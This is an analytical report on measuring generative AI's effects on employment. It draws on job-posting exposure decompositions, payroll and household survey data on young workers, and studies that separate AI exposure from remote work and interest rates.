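The Purdue sample comes from *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), the most detailed study of what postings contain. Wang, Wei and Wang grouped 188 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025 by occupation, industry and seniority, and drew 5 percent of each group in every half-year. One language model then extracted between 3 and 10 tasks from each posting, and another classified each task by whether AI could halve the time it takes, using classes like those in the Eloundou ratings. Tasks linked to specialized skills counted double. Each posting has its own exposure score, so an occupation's score can change when employers rewrite its ads.

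Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs, or because the same jobs involve fewer exposed tasks. The study separates the two with a decomposition:

Change in average exposure = Σ (change in share × old exposure) + Σ (old share × change in exposure) + Σ (change in share × change in exposure)

Each sum runs over all job groups, and a group's share is its fraction of all postings. Suppose half of all postings are for copywriters, with exposure 0.8, and half are for store managers, with exposure 0.2. The average exposure is 0.50. Later, copywriters make up 40 percent of postings and their exposure has dropped to 0.7, while store managers make up 60 percent and stay at 0.2. The average is now 0.40. The change of −0.10 is the sum of −0.06 from the shift toward store managers, −0.05 from the rewritten copywriter jobs, and +0.01 from the overlap between the two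 changes.

In the real data, average exposure peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered. The table shows how much each part contributed from the third quarter of 2023 onward, relative to 2021. The percentages are based on absolute values.

| Postings | Shift between job groups | Change within job groups | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
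| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

The groups are narrower than occupations, so the 52 percent also includes shifts between industries and levels of seniority. A separate calculation in the study isolates occupations. Average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 after it. Changes in the mix of jobs explain about two-thirds of that decline, and occupations account for about 90 percent of that share. By this calculation, roughly 60 percent of the decline came from employers advertising in different occupations. An index that gave every occupation a fixed score would capture that 60 percent and miss most of the rest.

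The total decline is only 0.015, under 4 percent of the starting level, so the percentages are shares of a small change. Among senior postings, the shift away from exposed jobs began in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so something other than generative AI must have started it. The timing of the change within job groups fits AI better. That change stayed near zero until the third quarter of 2023, around when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for companies, and then grew. It persisted when the researchers compared postings only within the same industry. Wang and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this change. Employers may have stopped asking people to do tasks that AI now does, but they may also have started writing their ads differently, for example with AI's help.

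### How long is the lead?

At an individual employer, job postings precede hiring by only a short time. Bagger, Fontaine and colleagues linked Danish online ads to employment records in *Vacancies, Employment Outcomes and Firm Growth* (2021) and found that two-thirds of the extra hiring that follows a posting happens within two months.

Whole economies change direction more slowly. In February 2008, the Conference Board's count of US job ads was lower than a year earlier, while employment was still slightly higher. In February 2010, ads were growing again, but employment was still lower than a year earlier. The most careful measurements come from Australia, where the Reserve Bank correlated quarterly changes in online job ads with employment growth in the same quarter and in later ones.

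| Employment growth in | 2000 to mid-2013 | Mid-2008 to mid-2010 | Mid-2010 to mid-2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same quarter | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| The next quarter | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| The quarter after that | 0.31 | 0.18 | −0.34 |

Over the whole period, job ads led employment by one or two quarters. Ads were strongly linked to the next quarter's employment during the financial crisis, but most of the lead disappeared in the slower market after 2010. The last two columns cover only 8 and 12 quarters, so their estimates are imprecise. Adding ads to a simple model based on past employment growth raised the share of next-quarter variation it explained from 31 to 49 percent. But when the bank's economists used models with ads to forecast, the forecasts were only slightly better than the simple model's.

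These estimates describe ordinary slumps, and there is only one episode for AI-exposed occupations. Postings for these occupations peaked in March and April 2022, and employment of their youngest workers began to fall that November, seven or eight months later. Iscenko and Curto Millet interpret the fall in employment as a delayed result of the fall in postings. If they are right, postings led employment in this episode, but AI caused neither decline.

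*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau study based on official hiring records, fits that reading poorly. It found that early-career hires in exposed industries fell abruptly relative to hires of older workers in the same industries when ChatGPT was released. If most hiring follows a posting within two months, a freeze that began in spring should have reduced hires by summer. The delay may have occurred because employers had so many unfilled openings in early 2022 that they could cut their advertising for months and still hire as many people as before. The data so far have not settled which account is right.

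The lead also depends on the smallest fall in employment a monitor can detect. In the earlier example of an occupation of 1,000 people, cutting hiring by a fifth lowered employment by 2 percent in a year. If the cut lasts and a tenth of the workers keep leaving each year, the fall reaches 3.8 percent after two years and 5.4 percent after three. Postings therefore lead the detectable fall by a year if survey noise hides anything smaller than 2 percent, and by more than two and a half years if it hides anything smaller than 5 percent. The lead is shorter for workers in their early twenties, because so many of them are new hires that their employment reacts much sooner.

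### Ads without hires, and hires without ads

Online ads cover some occupations far better than others. LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* summarizes economist Marissa Hashizume's comparison of 11.5 million postings with the job changes that workers reported in the CPS in 2025. Most of the 22 broad occupational groups made up similar shares of postings and job changes, but for a few the shares were very different.

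| Occupational group | Share of postings | Share of job changes |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 14% | 5% |
| Computer and mathematical | 7% | 4% |
| Construction and extraction | 2% | 6% |

Hospitals recruit heavily online, while many construction workers find jobs through contacts, subcontractors or union halls. Employers may advertise one remote software job in dozens of states. If these differences stay constant, they do little harm to an index that compares each occupation with its own past, but they distort a total that adds occupations together. Changes in recruiting habits are a more serious problem. Many hires also happen without a recorded vacancy. Work Shift cites research by Steven Davis and colleagues in which more than 40 percent of hires took place at establishments that had reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month.

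Conversely, an ad may not lead to a hire. Some employers advertise to collect résumés or after they have already chosen a candidate, and AI has made such ads easier to write. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) describes an experiment run in June and July 2023 on an online marketplace for freelance work. Randomly selected employers who were about to post their first job could have a language model draft the ad from a sentence or two. About 75 percent accepted, and most of them published the draft unedited, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*.

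Employers with access to AI were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time writing it, but they made no more hires. That implies 16 percent fewer hires per posting, close to the 15 percent drop the experiment measured. The extra postings came from employers who were less intent on hiring. The drafts were also more generic and gave applicants less information about the skills required. The researchers estimate that applicants' wasted time cost six times as much as employers saved.

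Job postings could fail as an early warning if AI drafting tools increase postings enough to hide a fall in openings caused by AI. If AI eliminated 10 percent of genuine openings while AI drafting raised the number of postings per opening by 19 percent, the index would rise by about 7 percent (0.90 × 1.19 ≈ 1.07). That is close to a worst case, because the experiment covered only first-time employers, and experienced employers have much less room to post more. In *More, but Worse*, an earlier draft of the study, Wiles and Horton (2024) report that only 25 percent of first-time employers who start a posting publish it, compared with 92 percent of experienced ones.

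Generic drafts also weaken the evidence from the content of postings. If AI-written ads describe tasks more vaguely, a language model that scores those tasks could show a change in exposure even when the jobs haven't changed. The decline within job groups in the Purdue study began while AI ad-writing tools were spreading.

Comparing postings with hires in the same occupational group, as Hashizume did, would help detect such inflation. If postings hold steady while hires fall, the index is probably overstating demand. A worker shortage can produce the same pattern, because employers leave ads up when nobody suitable applies. Wages help distinguish the two, since employers who cannot find workers usually raise their offers.

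## What do shifts in employment shares show so far?

Unlike job postings, payroll records and household surveys measure actual employment. If AI displaces people, the occupations it affects should make up a smaller share of all workers or of an age group. Employment shares are a better guide than headcounts because the labor force grows, so an occupation can add workers while its share falls.

Since ChatGPT's release, occupations' shares of total US employment have shifted only a little faster than in earlier periods. The shift among workers aged 22 to 25 has been much larger, and it has been away from occupations exposed to AI. Studies often seem to contradict each other because some look at all workers and others only at young ones, and because some count jobs and others count unemployed people.

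### Measuring the mix of occupations

The dissimilarity index is the usual summary of shifts in employment shares. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in occupations' shares between two dates.

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share at the end | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 30% | 26% | −4 |
| Care assistants | 20% | 23% | +3 |
| Builders | 50% | 51% | +1 |

Ignoring the signs, the changes add up to 8 percentage points. The formula halves this total because the sum counts each shift twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The resulting index of 4 means that 4 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

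The index depends on how finely occupations are divided. Suppose the clerks consist of data entry clerks, whose share falls from 15 to 10 percent, and receptionists, whose share rises from 15 to 16 percent. Counting them separately makes four occupations, the changes add up to 10 points, and the index is 5 instead of 4, although the economy is the same. Index values are comparable only if they use the same list of occupations.

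The Budget Lab at Yale applies the index to the Current Population Survey and compares the months since November 2022 with the periods when computers and the internet spread. After 33 months, it found the mix of occupations changing faster than in the past. But the difference was not large and had appeared before AI came into wide use at work, as Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reported in October 2025. In a Brookings article, members of the team wrote that if AI were automating jobs at scale, they would expect fewer people in the occupations at greatest risk, but they found broad stability.

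According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Yale researchers' 2026 update again found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. A follow-up by Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn accounted for underlying differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and found the same. But Meng and Chen showed that such null results cannot yet rule out severe displacement per hour of AI use.

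The dissimilarity index also has limitations that more data would not fix. If AI removed 5 percent of the jobs in every occupation, employment shares would stay the same and the index would be zero. If online shopping moved people from shops to warehouses, the index would rise even if generative AI played no part. If employers replaced beginners with experienced staff in the same occupation, the index would not change.

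### A century of occupational change

A much longer record helps in judging what counts as a large shift. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) used census data going back to 1880. They sorted workers into 20 broad occupational groups and added up the absolute changes in the groups' shares over each decade, a total they call churn. Churn is twice the dissimilarity index, which halves that total, so it would be 8 in the three-occupation example.

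Employment shares shifted most from 1940 to 1970, when farming's share fell by more than 13 percentage points and transportation's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railroads. The period from 1990 to 2017 had the smallest shifts since 1880, although Frey and Osborne published their warning about automation near the end of it.

Change has been faster since then, and Deming and his co-authors ask whether the pandemic or technology is the reason. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment between 2013 and 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs while the economy added more than 19 million. The share of office and administrative jobs fell by 22 percent between 2012 and 2022, after a 12 percent fall in the decade before. Both declines began long before ChatGPT, which fits the Yale finding that the mix of occupations started to change faster before generative AI arrived. Anyone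 tracking a decline in office employment today therefore has to ask how much of it would have happened anyway.

Even a technology as disruptive as the mechanization of agriculture might change employment shares only slightly in its first few years. Farming's share of US employment fell by about 4 percentage points per decade from 1880. At that rate, it would fall 1.4 points in three and a half years, roughly the time from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026. Factories were also slow to electrify, and only half of their capacity ran on electricity by the early 1920s.

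AI has spread much faster than electricity did, and nearly half of US workers already use it, so the pace of past changes is only a loose guide. Deming and his co-authors suggest watching for large but steady declines in AI-exposed jobs' share of employment, especially in sectors where people don't buy much more as they get richer, as happened with food.

### Young workers in the payroll records

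The most closely watched signal comes from ADP's payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University first published their findings in August 2025 and have revised them since. Their 2026 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended the data to June 2026.

The economists kept only firms that appear in the records in every month from January 2021, leaving between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They used ADP's job titles to identify each worker's occupation. They then ranked the occupations by the Eloundou exposure scores, split them into five groups, and tracked the number of workers in each group and age band since November 2022. The groups contain similar numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. In the version of the sample behind Stanford's public dashboard, the most exposed fifth of occupations held 38 percent of the jobs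 and the least exposed fifth held 6 percent.

Their six findings are:

1. The payroll records show no widespread job displacement across the economy.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19 percent below the level it would have reached by growing as fast as that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened steadily since August 2025.
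4. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, and not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.
5. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly assists people, employment was flat or rising.
6. Employers have adjusted the number of jobs, while base pay has barely reacted.

Employment growth in the sample is evidence against general displacement. Total employment rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent.

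Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent, while employment rose in every older group, by as much as 11 percent for those aged 35 to 40. The fall came entirely from the two most exposed fifths of occupations, where employment of 22- to 25-year-olds dropped by about 11 percent, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Over the same period, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths also grew by about 10 percent, so employers were not abandoning these occupations.

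The pattern does not depend on a few large occupations. Employment of young workers rose in about 60 percent of the least exposed occupations and in about 30 percent of the most exposed ones. The pattern also holds with five other exposure scores. Under those scores, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent.

### What a 19 percent gap means

The headline figure is a kept-pace gap, which shows how far employment of an exposed group lies below the level it would have reached by growing as fast as a less exposed group:

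Kept-pace gap = 1 − (exposed group's employment ÷ less exposed group's employment), with both set to 1 in November 2022

The exposed young workers stood at 0.89 in June 2026 and their less exposed peers at 1.10, a gap of 19 percent (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap is smaller than the 21-percentage-point difference between their growth rates because it is measured relative to the higher level, 1.10.

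Employment in the exposed group fell by 11 percent, and the rest of the 19 percent gap reflects growth elsewhere. The gap therefore does not mean that AI destroyed 19 percent of young people's jobs, and very different events can produce a gap of the same size.

| Exposed group | Less exposed group | Kept-pace gap |
|---|---|---|
| −11% (actual) | +10% (actual) | 19% |
| −19% | No change | 19% |
| No change | +23% | 19% |

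In the last row, no occupation has lost jobs. Readers can't tell that case from the middle row if a headline reports only the gap, so a useful monitor also publishes the two growth rates.

For every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, 57 worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 in the rest. By June 2026, the exposed occupations employed about 51 and the rest about 47, or 98 in total. If the exposed occupations had grown as fast as the rest, they would have employed 63 young workers, 12 more than they did. About half of that gap is a decline in employment, and the other half is growth that did not happen. The exposed occupations' share of young workers' jobs fell from 57 to about 52 percent.

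The people counted also change over time, since workers leave the age group when they turn 26. The decline means that fewer people in their early twenties now hold these jobs, which can happen even if no one is dismissed.

Some of the people missing from the exposed occupations probably took jobs in less exposed ones, which widens the gap from both sides. The economists found that growth in less exposed occupations offset most, but not all, of the decline. The gap therefore includes both displacement and reallocation, and workers need different help in each case. The economists present the gap as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect. It shrinks when they account for education, some differences between the groups predate ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

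The employment gap among young workers and the little change in Yale's index can both be accurate. In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the dashboard's ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall in that group's employment would amount to about 0.8 percent of all jobs (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.19). Even if all of those people had moved to other occupations, the dissimilarity index for the whole workforce would be less than one point higher. An index that covers all ages is therefore nearly useless for detecting such a change, however serious it is for people entering work.

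### Why the headline figure changed

The study first reported a 13 percent decline, then 16 percent and then 19 percent. The third figure was calculated differently from the first two, so the three figures don't form a single series.

| Data through | Decline adjusted for firm-level shocks | Kept-pace gap |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | — |
| June 2026 | — | 19% |

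On the kept-pace measure, the gap widened by 4 percentage points in 11 months. Comparing the original 13 percent with the latest 19 percent gives 6 points instead.

The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) led with the 16 percent figure, which came from a regression that controls for changes affecting each firm as a whole. If a software company that employs many young programmers loses a big customer and cuts every kind of job by a fifth, the regression ignores that cut because it compares exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm and month. The kept-pace gap includes the cut, even if AI had nothing to do with the lost customer, because the company now employs fewer young programmers.

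The economists switched to the kept-pace gap because anyone can compute it from two growth rates, without modeling choices. They had also improved how they match ADP's job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles. These changes left the raw pattern much the same but affected the firm-adjusted estimates more. In the 2026 version, those estimates still point to declines among young workers in the two most exposed fifths, though their precision varies by sample. The kept-pace gap is easier to check than the firm-adjusted estimates, but it doesn't control for shocks that hit particular firms.

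Stanford's monthly dashboard, which uses the same kind of data, shows yearly growth rates instead. In the update with data to April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had been shrinking by 3.8 percent a year in exposed occupations and growing by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Over the 41 months since November 2022, those rates add up to a fall of about 12 percent and a rise of about 7 percent, which leaves employment in exposed occupations about 18 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the least exposed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reported faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. The most useful thing to watch for in the dashboard is probably whether the gap spreads to older workers, since that would be harder to explain by a freeze in graduate recruitment.

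### Hiring, pay and the way people use AI

An employer can end up with fewer young workers by hiring fewer or by losing more. The Stanford economists calculated both rates for each age and exposure group. Since 2022, hiring and separations have both fallen at every age and level of exposure, which is typical of a labor market where few people change jobs. Among young workers, the drop in separations was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure. If employers had been dismissing young people because of AI, separations should have risen in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Instead, a gap in hiring opened after 2022 between more and less exposed young workers.

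Layoff statistics would therefore have missed this change, but they may capture the next one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. They also warn that hiring and leaving affect each other. If fewer people quit, an employer has fewer jobs to fill, so hiring falls even though the employer wants the same number of staff.

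Pay has not been an early indicator either, as trends in base salary hardly differ by age or exposure. Starting pay for young people hired into exposed jobs showed no obvious relationship with exposure. Among workers who stayed with one firm, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age and the differences were small compared with the gap in employment. Salaries may be slow to adjust. The payroll data also leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that score high on exposure.

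The finding on how people use AI is the most informative about the mechanism. The Stanford economists used Anthropic's split of Claude conversations into automated use and collaborative use, which they call complementary. For each age group, they related an occupation's employment growth to its automated, complementary and overall use together. The figures below show the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in automation or complementary use.

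| Age | Automation | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5 percent level. The link between automation and weaker employment is strong for the youngest workers and fades steadily with age. Complementary use is associated with slightly faster employment growth, but the link is clear only for workers in their forties. When the economists replaced the March 2025 usage data with later releases, the youngest group's estimate was −8.4 for automation and turned slightly negative for complementary use. The link with automation therefore looks fairly robust, while any benefit of complementary use for young people is unproven.

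The usage data have the bias described earlier because they reflect who Claude's customers are. Occupations with a high share of automated use also tend to have more use overall, although the regression is meant to separate the two.

A possible reason for the age pattern is that AI is good at codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures, and poor at tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. The Stanford economists built indices of both kinds from official occupation data. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. The result for codified knowledge is no longer significant once they account for the share of workers with a degree, so it may reflect a general weakness in graduate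 jobs instead of an effect of AI.

A comparison of states gives a similar result. The economists divided the states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the labor force. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. States with heavy use may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

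Young women have lost more ground than young men, on average, because they more often work in the exposed occupations that are shrinking.

### What household surveys show

Household surveys cover people missing from payroll records, including those without a job. The most direct test of harm is whether unemployment has risen among exposed workers relative to other workers.

Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30 percent with none. Since ChatGPT's release, the unemployment rate may have risen slightly more for the exposed workers, but the difference is indistinguishable from zero. The unemployment rate of young workers in exposed occupations was flat.

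They then looked at hiring, which they could track because the survey interviews the same people in successive months. They counted the 22- to 25-year-olds who reported a job they had not held a month earlier, and sorted the new jobs by exposure. About 2 percent of young people started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate held steady. In 2024, the rate for exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point relative to the unexposed rate. On average since ChatGPT's release, young people's entry into exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 showed no such fall.

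The 14 percent figure is only just statistically significant. A young person who was not hired into an exposed job may have stayed in another job, found work in a different field or gone back to school. Surveys also record job changes less reliably than employment. TechInformed reports that on March 8, 2026, Anthropic corrected the chart of job starts, which had the labels of the exposed and unexposed groups swapped.

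Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory repeated the unemployment comparison with newer data in July 2026 and again found no relative worsening for exposed workers. Hiring of young people into highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year. The national unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Anthropic's own researchers have published evidence against the speed of that forecast, which makes a commercial slant in their results less likely, though the company sells the product under study.

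The summer of 2026 allowed a sharper test, because new graduates look for work at the same time every year. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Their unemployment rate is usually nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so comparing summer with spring would raise a false alarm every year. Fairlie and Wu instead compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

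Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in 2026 relative to that of older graduates or of young people without a degree. They also counted people who want a job but are not actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed" and whom the official rate leaves out. Including this group raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but the wider measure showed no significant increase in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available.

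A result that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest effect, especially in a survey with few recent graduates. But these results make it hard to argue that AI had shut the class of 2026 out of work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees. It concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak labor market, because young people without degrees are much less exposed to AI. The argument is weaker if graduates who can't find office work compete for other jobs, since that would raise unemployment among people without degrees too.

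### Graduates who find work elsewhere

The survey and payroll results are consistent if many young people who miss out on exposed jobs find other work. When a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, there are fewer young programmers but unemployment does not rise. This is a loss for the graduate, and an indicator of it has to measure what kind of work graduates get.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores college majors instead of occupations. Each major's score is the average exposure score of the occupations its recent graduates entered before generative AI. If 60 percent of a major's graduates entered an occupation with a score of 0.6 and 40 percent entered one with a score of 0.1, the major scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.40. Because the score uses these older career paths, it does not change when graduates start to avoid the exposed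 occupations. A score based on current jobs would miss the people who were pushed out.

*Graduating into Disruption* reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates with the most exposed majors. Part of the earnings loss came from a move into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu reached a different conclusion, but they mostly asked whether graduates as a whole had become more likely to be unemployed, which can stay the same while graduates in particular subjects do worse. Majors also have an advantage over occupations for early warning, because they are known even for people who have never had a job.

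### Official records in three countries

ADP's records cover only its customers, so it is useful to check them against government data. *You're (not) Hired*, the Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker, uses records that link employers to their workers. They give each worker's industry and state but not occupation, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state, such as finance in New York, by their exposure to AI.

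In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment, mainly because hiring dropped. This figure is not directly comparable to the 19 percent gap in the Stanford data, because Tucker's age group is narrower and exposed industries also employ people in less exposed jobs, such as cleaners and drivers. Both sources still show that fewer young people were hired where exposure is high. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to changes in interest rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that, once Tucker's figures are adjusted, some of the trends may predate ChatGPT.

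Not every US study finds losses. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, using data through 2024, found that employment tended to rise in sectors more exposed to AI. Beginners could still have lost jobs, since they are a small part of any sector's workforce. Sector employment would be expected to rise if firms that use AI sell more and grow.

The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. The same pattern appears in the United States, even though French job protection is stronger.

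Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark's official registers as in the United States. But the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the study. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect the firms that promote it to cut back on them most. But encouragement may be a poor measure of use, because many employees use AI without being asked. Firms may also hold back on hiring because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet. Or something else may be reducing the hiring of young people at all of these firms.

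In the United States, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found the opposite at the firm level. Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The two studies cover different firms and define adoption differently. Firms that choose to adopt AI may also have been planning to hire fewer junior workers for other reasons.

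## Is AI the cause, or remote work, interest rates and education?

Employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in AI-exposed occupations, but those occupations also differ from others in ways besides AI exposure. More of their workers can do the job from home, more hold degrees, and many work in industries that hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Any of these differences could be a confounder, a factor that is correlated with AI exposure and could itself have caused the decline.

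Remote work is the hardest of the three alternatives to separate from AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) ranked 683 occupations separately by the Eloundou AI exposure ratings and by how often employers offered remote work in them in 2021 and 2022. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers, accountants and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians, janitors and construction laborers are near the bottom.

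Remote feasibility is both a sign of AI risk and a confounder. Jobs that people can do entirely at a computer belong on a watch list, but many of them moved out of the office in 2020, and the move may have changed whom employers want to hire. If hiring of beginners falls in these jobs, the fall alone isn't enough to tell whether AI or remote work caused it.

### Entering both exposures at once

Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The hiring data came from Revelio Labs, which assembled it mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and the postings came from Lightcast. Hires counted as junior if they were in the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels, and postings counted as junior if they asked for no more than three years' experience.

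In all four countries, the junior share of new hires started falling in late 2022 and ended roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. The simultaneous fall suggests a common cause, but AI, remote work and higher interest rates had all reached the four countries by then.

To separate AI from remote work, Lambert and Schindler related the change in the junior share after 2022 to both exposures together:

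Change in junior share = (a × AI exposure) + (b × remote exposure) + change common to all occupations

They measured both exposures in standard deviations. The table shows their estimates of a and b, in percentage points, with each exposure entered alone and with both entered together.

| Comparison | Exposure | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed occupations within states | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
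| Detailed occupations within states | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Broad occupations within firms | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Broad occupations within firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |

Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict less junior hiring when analyzed separately. By 2025, an increase of two standard deviations in either one went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires and about 3 points in the share of postings open to people with little experience. Two standard deviations is roughly the difference in remote exposure between construction carpenters and financial analysts, so about one in 20 hires of financial analysts switched from junior to senior relative to carpenters. When the analysis includes both exposures, the remote effect barely changes and the AI effect shrinks by about 70 percent. In the postings data, the AI effect changes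 sign.

The overlap between the exposures explains why the AI estimate shrinks so much. A regression that includes only one of two related exposures credits it with part of the other's effect:

Estimate alone = own effect + r × effect of the other exposure

Here r is the number of standard deviations by which one exposure tends to rise when the other rises by one. An r of 0.66 fits the first comparison. It gives −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) = −1.35 for AI, and −1.42 + 0.66 × (−0.41) = −1.69 for remote work, almost exactly the published estimates. (The figure of 0.77 is higher because it compares rankings and counts every occupation equally.)

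A joint regression can still attribute the decline to the wrong exposure if that exposure is measured more accurately. The remote-work measure records what employers actually offered, while the AI scores are GPT-4's estimates from 2023. Lambert and Schindler tested this with a simulation in which AI caused the entire decline and the AI scores contained random errors. In the hiring data, the errors had to be as large as the real differences between occupations before the regression wrongly attributed the decline to remote work in 5 percent of the runs, and in the postings data it never did.

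This makes random error an unlikely explanation, but the errors could still follow a pattern. The 2023 ratings are poor at predicting which office tasks people use AI for, so the remote measure could track real AI use in offices better than the AI score does. Lambert and Schindler partly addressed this by trying two other AI scores, one of them based on Claude usage, and a second remote measure. The remote effect was larger than the AI effect in 22 of 24 combinations. It also remained when they dropped any one occupational group, including computer occupations. The clearest exception by country was the United Kingdom, where both effects on hiring remained in the comparison within regions.

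### Why remote teams might hire fewer beginners

Lambert and Schindler's explanation is that beginners cost more to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are somewhere else. An employer hires a beginner partly for the work that person does now and partly for the experienced worker the person may become. In their model:

Value of a junior = (yearly surplus + promotion rate × value of a senior) ÷ (discount rate + promotion rate + rate of leaving)

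The yearly surplus is what the junior produces, minus the wage and the cost of the time senior colleagues spend supervising. In this invented example, a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, the discount rate is 5 percent, and 20 percent of juniors leave each year. Juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, so the firm hires them in proportion to their value.

| Situation | Yearly surplus | Promotion rate | Value of a junior | Junior share of hires |
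|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team in the office | $5,000 | 25% | $60,000 | 38% |
| Supervision costs more | $0 | 25% | $50,000 | 33% |
| Juniors learn more slowly | $5,000 | 20% | $55,600 | 36% |
| Both | $0 | 20% | $44,400 | 31% |

AI could reduce the junior share of hires by lowering the yearly surplus a firm gains from hiring a junior, if software does part of the work juniors used to do. The share also falls when supervision gets more expensive, so a fall alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

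*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog, provides direct evidence for the supervision mechanism. It reports that at a Fortune 500 company, people who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, and younger workers benefited most. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After they reopened, it went back to hiring beginners, except for teams spread across several locations, where it still preferred experienced people. Interest rates or a general slump would not explain that difference between teams in the same company.

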